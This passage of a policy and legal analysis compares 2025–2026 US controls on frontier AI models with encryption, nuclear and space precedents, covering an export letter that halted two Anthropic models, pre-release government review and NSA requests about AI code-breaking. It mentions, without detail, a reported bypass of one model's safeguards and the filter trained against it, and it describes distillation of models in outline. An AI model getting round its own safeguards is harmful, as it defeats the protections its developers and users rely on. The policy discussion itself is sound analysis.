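None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission to release a model. A state can punish a company for hiding its safety plan or failing to report an accident, but no official has to approve the plan first. The laws are therefore closer to the rule that space companies must tell passengers about the risks than to a launch licence. The Trump administration still considered some of these requirements excessive, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy.

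### What the government did not do

Between 2020 and the end of 2026, the government did not impose anything close to the state ownership of 1946. It did not take over any frontier developer or claim title to any company's models. It bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but the stake came without a board seat, and Intel was not a frontier developer.

The United States also did not adopt a general secrecy rule for AI research. Companies kept many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and ordinary classification still applied to the government's own work, but no law made new machine learning results secret as soon as they were discovered. The weights rule would have let developers publish any model, however powerful.

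No federal rule banned the sale of frontier models to Americans, though the June 2026 letter to Anthropic interrupted such sales as a side effect of an export requirement.

### Scoring the 2025 weights rule

The weights rule is a useful test of the scoring rule because the government wrote it specifically for frontier models, and its full history, from January 2025 to November 2026, is documented. The table first gives the score for the weights rule as the Biden administration issued it.

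| Row | What the weights rule did | Nuclear monopoly | Encryption | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Left developers in possession of their weights | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Secrecy of research | Exempted whatever developers published; required a licence to send closed weights abroad | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Domestic sale | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission before release | Nothing at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
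| Foreign sale | Required licences, with easy terms for allies and presumed denial for China | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Role of courts | Nothing; no company had a refusal to challenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leverage through purchasing | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction over time | Too early to say | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | +1 | +3 |

Encryption gets a zero on secrecy because it matches the AI rules only in part. The exemption for published weights looks very much like the freedom that programmers won for published source code in 2000, but the encryption precedent also predicts that officials will ask researchers for voluntary review, and the weights rule contained no such request. Encryption also gets a zero on foreign sale, because it predicts licences at first and nearly free sale later, and the later stage could not yet have arrived in January 2025.

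This rule has zeros in the rows on domestic sale and release because it was an export rule. It could hardly have restricted sales within the United States, so the zeros are not evidence that officials wanted those sales to be free. Judging those rows requires the record as a whole.

The withdrawal changes the scores. No company ever had to apply for a licence to export weights, and the department deleted the restriction on China along with everything else. Space therefore drops from +1 to 0 on both secrecy and foreign sale, because the government did what that precedent predicts and then undid it. Encryption does not gain those points, because it predicts a period of actual licensing before sales become free, and there was none.

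The withdrawal also counts in the row on direction. The nuclear monopoly loses another point there, since that precedent predicts no loosening for about eight years and the government abandoned this control in four months. Encryption and space both stay at zero. The senators' complaint about burdened American companies fits encryption, and their warning about Chinese substitutes fits either precedent. But a new president had also just taken office and was discarding his predecessor's AI policy, so this one case doesn't show which cause was decisive.

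The final totals are −4 for the nuclear monopoly and +1 each for encryption and space. Encryption and space each get their remaining point from private ownership, which both predict, so they are tied at 0 on the rows where they differ. If the rule had taken effect and lasted, space would have led by two points.

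## Can export law reach an AI model, as it reached encryption software?

The 2025 weights rule never stopped anyone from exporting a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped exports of two models with a letter to one company, and the letter took effect the same day. This new use of export law left open whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export, and whether the constitutional protection of free speech limits such controls, as one appeals court thought it did for encryption.

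### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks, and anyone could buy access to it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix software weaknesses. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

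At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company broke it.

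The rule applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. A customer's location or payment card doesn't show this. A Brazilian student in Chicago is a foreign person and her American roommate is not, though both may log in from the same address. Giving the Brazilian student access would have been an unlicensed export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no time to build one, so it disabled both models for everybody that night and kept its other models on sale.

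Someone had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much it mattered. Rozenshtein relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a grave weakness and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later identified the source as researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

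Outsiders had little evidence with which to judge the dispute. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department's researchers had a much better opinion of Fable 5 than the secretary's letter implied.

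### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, it came back first because the government could name everyone who would use it.

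On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. And the company made several promises to the government:

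- It would give designated officials early access to any model that substantially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards.
- It would supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing.

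Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But the promises were probably among the conditions for getting the models back. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" shortly before granting the exemption. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

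### An unusually broad "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department sends "is informed" letters fairly regularly but doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually require a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment to get a licence before dealing with particular customers in China. A public rule often follows. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

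Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second was a power in the 2018 export control act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

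The regulation concerns a short list of countries, yet the letter also covered people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Toronto. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on this regulation. Officials could reasonably argue for a broad control because a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, since an intelligence service can open an account anywhere under a false name.

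On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the procedure for using the emerging-technology power. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they pointed out that agencies must consult each other and give public notice before the department identifies a technology for control. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the export requirement lifted.

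Mayer Brown suggests that the department could have put models above a published technical threshold in the temporary category it used in 2020 for satellite-image software. That would have answered some of these questions, and all developers would have known whether the controls applied to their models.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The department can require licences only for exports and certain other transfers. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. Her request goes to a data centre in the United States, where a computer runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The letter applies only if something in this exchange is an export, which could be the model's weights, the text, or the use of the model itself.

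The lawyer never receives the model's weights, which are the part of a model that fits export law best. A control on the weights would not have affected Anthropic's customers. It would have mainly restricted the company's foreign staff, including, as Rozenshtein points out, some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

Even for foreign staff, the law is not entirely clear. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, and weights look more like object code because they are numbers that only a machine can use. The government could answer that weights are "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any such item. The definition lists "models" as an example of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and referred to something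 else.

The text a model sends back does cross the border. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contained the information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks, though a contract summary would not. On this reading, the department could perhaps make Anthropic withhold some answers from foreigners. To justify withholding all of them, it would have to show that the safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises another objection. Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and an answer that nobody has asked for doesn't exist yet. The department's own rules do not treat potential access to technology as a release of it.

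The letter therefore makes most sense if letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. But the department had advised since 2009 that remote computing was not an export, and that advice was still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that people release technology only when they reveal it, and that even "merely seeing an item briefly" may not be enough. The lawyer in Toronto sees nothing of how Fable 5 works. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

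The government could answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies. This can pass on a good part of the first model's ability without the weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that programmers can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts object code. That response is convincing for a lawyer who asks a model about one contract, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of queries. Lutnick's letter, however, treated the two alike.

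Only the access reading is broad enough to support everything the letter demanded, but it has the least basis in the regulations as they stood in June.

### The bill on remote access

Five months before the letter, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

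This definition would cover the lawyer in Toronto, as well as a foreign engineer in San Francisco who uses a model in an Oregon data centre. But the department would still have to establish that a hosted model is an item under its jurisdiction. The sponsors were mostly thinking about chips. In the debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), one supporter complained that Chinese companies could rent American hardware they were not allowed to buy.

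Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". The Democrat who managed the debate for his party said only that the law did not explicitly cover remote access. A court would not have to accept either man's reading of an older statute, but both statements agree with the department's advice since 2009. Together, the statements and the advice make it hard to present the June letter as a routine use of existing powers.

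The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June, so Lutnick could not rely on it.

Sanctions law might have suited a remote service better than export law. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", and an AI company could argue that its model's answers fall under that exemption.

### What the encryption cases decided

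In the 1990s three men sued over the encryption rules on free-speech grounds. All three wanted to distribute source code.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department told him that he could export the book, but it classed a disk containing the same code as a munition. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington ruled against him, holding that courts could not review the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but upheld the restriction because officials were concerned with what the code could do, not with the ideas in it. Control over encryption exports then moved to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the free-speech question.

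Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the export rules was more successful, at least for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, in source code and in English instructions for writing the program. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. It dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued. He won in the district court, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled in his favour by two votes to one.

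In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. American courts are very suspicious of these. The judges objected to officials' freedom to refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result. The majority also rejected the argument that the rules did less harm because they covered only exports, since the right that mattered was Bernstein's right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him.

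The majority ruled on source code, which people write partly for one another to read, but not on object code. One of the two judges in the majority saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code is often not expressive, and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case, according to the Internet Library.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which is therefore not binding precedent. Before the rehearing, the government issued the January 2000 rule that freed most encryption exports, and the court sent the case back to the district court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the district judge ruled that he lacked standing to challenge them (a plaintiff must show a real injury or the threat of one). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department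 of Justice* gives this history. Later courts and writers have often cited the 1999 opinion despite its withdrawal.

The ruling that survived is *Junger v. Daley*. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back because the government had just changed them. It told the lower court to consider what encryption code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

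Together, the cases give source code some protection but leave the government considerable room to restrict software for what it does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists later decisions in the government's favor. One court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. Another allowed the prosecution to proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

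### Are weights speech?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had represented Bernstein, applied his case to the June letter. It argued that code is still speech, and that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as AI models. It considered export controls especially easy to abuse when officials impose them on their own, without clear and fair standards.

Rozenshtein had already rejected a similar argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Programmers can read one another's source code, but even a specialist has to run a model or analyse its billions of weights by computer to learn what it does. Rozenshtein therefore compares weights to object code, which instructs a machine and doesn't communicate with a person.

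He also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to show how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would protect every object, because every object conveys information about itself in that sense.

Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write them down and discuss them. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of a model much more easily than it could suppress a paper on how to build one. Protection for such papers would leave little room for a secrecy law like the one of 1946.

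The comparison with object code also creates a problem for the government. If weights are like object code, they are probably not speech, but the deemed-export rule probably doesn't cover them either. To apply the rule anyway, officials would have to persuade a court that weights are too unreadable to be speech but informative enough to be "technology".

Rozenshtein's argument seems sound for weights. But the June letter led to customers losing a tool that many used for writing and research, and did not stop anyone from publishing weights. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting the use of models could violate users' rights. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code isn't speech. Mark and Scher likewise expect courts to protect text that a person produces with the help of a model. EFF's case is therefore stronger if it relies on what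 people do with a model rather than on the slogan that code is speech.

A lawsuit on behalf of users would still have been difficult. Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States, so the government could call their loss of access a side effect. A court might also decide that the letter was aimed at what the models could do, as the judge did with Karn's disk, and apply a test more lenient to the government.

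If a court did treat access to a model as protected speech, the government would have had trouble defending its procedure. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing system for speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and that officials must justify a refusal. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but six days later the House members still had to ask him what the criteria were. The Ninth Circuit had found much the same fault with the encryption rules.

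### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, sued the government over the letter in Washington on June 23. The company was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control act, and that no existing classification covered access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the model's answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction.

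The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

No judge decided whether access is an export, or whether the First Amendment protects it, so the department can send another letter based on the same theory. For this episode, encryption and space both score 0 on the "role of courts" row in the table of predictions. The encryption precedent predicts that people who sue over free speech will win concessions, but nothing suggests that a customer's week-old lawsuit caused the government to back down.

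### Published code and hosted models

The June episode most closely resembles the encryption controls in its effect on Americans. No statute limited the strength of encryption they could use, but many companies sold them the weak export version because a second product cost too much. Similarly, no law banned Fable 5 in the United States, but Americans lost access because Anthropic could not run a separate service for them. The effect in 2026 was far more severe because Americans lost the model entirely instead of getting a weaker version.

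The bargain that ended the controls also has a precedent in encryption. In December 1996 companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery, a feature the government wanted but customers did not. Anthropic regained its foreign customers after it changed its safeguards and promised officials early access to future models. In both cases the government used its control over exports to influence what companies built for everybody.

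The speed of the reversal fits only part of the encryption history. Officials lifted the secrecy orders on George Davida and the Seattle engineers in 1978, soon after the orders caused a public outcry, but the general export controls lasted two more decades. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick end to the June dispute because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry, which is the kind of commercial pressure we would expect from the encryption precedent. But Anthropic had also fixed the specific fault officials complained about, so we can't tell from this episode whether commercial pressure was decisive.

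The comparison fails because officials could withdraw Fable 5 after its release, but not encryption software. By the time a grand jury investigated Philip Zimmermann, people around the world had copies of PGP, and convicting him would not have removed them. Officials who wanted to control encryption software had to stop people from publishing it, so they ended up defending a licensing system for speech. With Fable 5, they could let the product go on sale to hundreds of millions of people, change their minds three days later and have it withdrawn that evening.

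They could do this only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If it had published them on June 9, the model would have been as hard to recall as PGP. The export regulations also do not cover published software.

Shutter control is a closer match for hosted models than anything in the history of encryption, because it also lets officials restrict a private service that is already running. But imaging companies accept that power as a condition of their licences, and the 2020 rules exempt many of them because foreign rivals sell comparable pictures. Anthropic had no licence when the letter arrived, and nobody had told it in advance when the government might intervene.

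## Does government review before release work like a launch licence?

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out how the government could see the most capable models before their release. Rocket companies cannot legally launch without passing a government review. An AI developer can legally skip its review, so whether that review works like a launch licence depends on what happens to a developer that skips it.

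### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review with four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser.
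3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and officials together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order imposes no duty on developers of covered models and sets no penalty for declining to take part. The test for coverage also measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

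The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order does not limit how long those partners may have it before its public release.

This section of the order ends with a clause that says nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, calls the government's later conduct, including the export controls on Anthropic, a "stark contradiction" of this clause. As a legal claim, that goes too far, because the clause limits only its own section and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on export law, which the order did not change.

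### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It had already shown officials its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it began with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

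OpenAI's statement and outside accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. The company wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government. If officials could remove a partner from the list, they were deciding who could buy an American product within the United States.

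Officials had not yet written the order's framework and had until August to do so. Nobody has published the test GPT-5.6 had to pass or why it passed on July 8.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on Saturday, August 1. Two days later the White House said the framework was final but did not release the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the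 framework.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models released that autumn, if any, went through the framework. GPT-5.6 remains the best-documented case of a staged release at the government's request, and it came before the framework was finished.

### Compared with a launch licence

| Feature | Launch licence | Review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute, the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 | An executive order |
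| Who decides | The FAA, a civilian agency, which consults the Pentagon | The NSA director, who consults civilian officials |
| Standard | Published, including a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | A classified test |
| Deadline | 180 days from an accepted application | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; none for public release |
| Reasons for refusal | Mainly public safety, national security and foreign policy | None listed, because officials have no formal power to refuse |
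| Appeal | A hearing, then the courts | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Liability and insurance | The company insures against claims; the government has promised to help with larger ones | No provision |

For a developer, the most important difference is probably that the AI standard is secret. A rocket company can calculate the expected casualties from a launch years before it applies, and change the design if the number is too high. An AI developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered, and may learn late in training that it is. Officials have a reason for secrecy, since a published test could show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA most.

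Companies cannot appeal because the review is voluntary. A judge can examine the FAA's decision to refuse a licence, but there is little for a judge to overturn when officials ask a company to wait and it agrees.

A launch licence also protects its holder, but the review gives AI developers no such protection. Officials had reportedly approved the release of Fable 5, but Anthropic had to switch it off three days later. A rocket company, by contrast, can appeal if the FAA halts its launch.

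### The case that it is a licence in practice

The left-leaning Center for American Progress published Conner's fullest version of the argument in August. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the administration now acts like a licensing agency because it decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best models off the market. Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

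Writers with different politics reached the same conclusion. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had argued this when Trump signed the order, before the events that seemed to confirm it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) more cautiously called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much official machinery it created.

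Conner's main worry is favouritism. In a secret system, he writes, an administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, and he allows that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate.

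The argument relies on a guess about why OpenAI complied. Altman's post shows that the company would have preferred an open launch, but not that it feared an export letter. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with a government that is also a customer, or found the officials' concerns reasonable.

### The case that it is cooperation

Developers were showing models to the government before anyone had threatened them. The James Madison Institute points out that since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing office examine models before release. The institute, which opposes a compulsory system, argued that laboratories could agree to share models with new abilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law. The GPT-5.6 episode looked much like that arrangement, apart from the restriction on customers.

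Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence by executive order alone. It would have needed an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without either, courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. Recent Supreme Court decisions support this view, because they have made judges less willing to find large new powers in old laws.

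This is a good argument that no formal licence exists, but it does little to rebut the claim that one exists in practice. Officials who lack the authority to require something have a strong reason to ask for it informally, and a court cannot easily block a request.

A case in which a developer declined the review and released its model anyway would settle the matter, but none is publicly known. The closest is Anthropic's, if David Sacks was right that the company refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before the letter came. But Anthropic had taken part in the testing, so its case does not show what officials would do to a company that skipped the review. It does suggest that they may punish a company for refusing a request about a model already on sale.

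Encryption and space both score 0 on the "permission before release" row of the table of predictions. The encryption precedent predicts that companies need no permission to release at home, but OpenAI delayed its launch by 12 days until officials cleared it. The space precedent predicts a compulsory licence with published standards and a deadline, but the government has created none of those.

### Proposals to put review into law

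Conner wants Congress to replace the informal system. He would consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, as long as the government had to disclose when it used the power, companies could challenge it in court and Congress could perhaps override it. He names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Several senators had also written to the administration to ask about the framework.

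A law like the one Conner describes would give officials more formal power than the June order does. It would also make the review more like launch licensing by giving developers some of the protections that rocket companies have. It would still differ from the FAA's system if developers could sell models unless officials acted to stop them.

### Who saw the cryptography results first?

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, which began around 1981, is a second parallel. In 2026 AI models began to find new attacks on encryption, and the companies that owned the models had to decide whom to tell.

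| Finding | Who knew before the public | What the companies published |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system (July) | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | The attack |
| Results on lattice cryptography (November 30) | A group of outside cryptographers and the US government | The results, with proofs |
| Weaknesses in encryption now in use (announced December 2) | The US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency and at least one other company | That the weaknesses exist |

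Anthropic disclosed the HAWK attack much as security researchers disclose any serious flaw. It told the designers in June and posted the attack to a public mailing list when it released its paper.

Anthropic did something similar with the lattice results. Lattice problems are the mathematical basis of several new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. Anthropic gave the results to several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that Anthropic also shared them with the government before publishing.

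The cryptographers could then tell the public how worried to be. The most prominent result was a quantum attack in which the number of operations grows much more slowly than experts had expected as one part of the system gets larger. But the current standards fix the size of that part, and at that size the attack needs far too many operations to be practical. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, or about 10³⁰¹, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ steps. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

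Only the third set of findings resembles the old conflict over secrecy. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

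Officials have revealed little more. On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies jointly confirmed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. A day later, NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a statement that named no affected algorithms, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). NIST expressed confidence in the new standards but apparently did not address the secret findings.

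Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that it was new and valid. When asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

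So the government learned of the weaknesses before the public and most cryptographers did, but it is less clear who decided to withhold them. The companies present the decision as their own, made after close consultation, while Whitehouse's answer suggests that the NSA had a large say. Nobody has mentioned a legal order. Anthropic and OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to withhold the attacks, because publishing them before people had replaced the vulnerable systems would help criminals. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

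Secrecy caused a problem that did not arise with the lattice papers. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that the people who know the details have promised not to reveal them. Other experts had to guess from official guidance. Some concluded that an elliptic-curve system used across much of the internet was affected, but Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, warned that people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian fears that panicked organisations will rush upgrades and break important systems.

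### From reviewing papers to pausing research

Authors who disagreed with the NSA under the 1981 scheme could turn to a committee, but no comparable body is publicly known to handle disputes over the weaknesses found in 2026. The scheme also covered only finished papers, whereas by late 2026 the NSA was asking laboratories to stop the research itself.

Reuters reported this on December 6, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to a summary of the story, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), three companies had held back such work at the NSA's request. Anthropic had held off since October, Google had nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused. Anthropic still published its lattice results on November 30, so its pause evidently did not prevent it from publishing some of what it had already found.

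Voluntary review worked in the 1980s partly because the field was small, and in 2026 the NSA had even fewer parties to persuade. Three companies control most of the strongest American models, so the NSA can slow a large share of the research by asking them.

These events matter for the "secrecy of research" row, where the encryption precedent predicts that researchers publish and officials ask for voluntary review. The scoring rule normally counts only legal acts and penalties, but no legal act could confirm a prediction about a request, so it makes more sense to count a request that companies followed. Encryption then gets +1, because Anthropic published most of what is known and the NSA relied on requests. Space gets −1, because that precedent predicts that officials will leave basic research alone.

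Encryption could become the weaker precedent on this point if the NSA turns its requests into rules. Reuters reports that the agency has sent companies proposals that would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening their models' safeguards against such use. A binding limit on what Americans could do with a model would resemble the limits on image sharpness in satellite licences. The proposals are also closer to the compulsory review that George Davida feared than the NSA's reviews of papers in the 1980s were.

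The right to a first look would also let the NSA learn of a new attack before most of the people who could defend against it, and the agency might prefer to use the attack to read foreign messages rather than disclose it. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

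## Does the government use its buying power over AI firms as it does over space firms?

The NSA got laboratories to pause code-breaking research by asking. The government can also pay companies to do what it wants, or stop paying them, and it has influenced space companies this way for decades.

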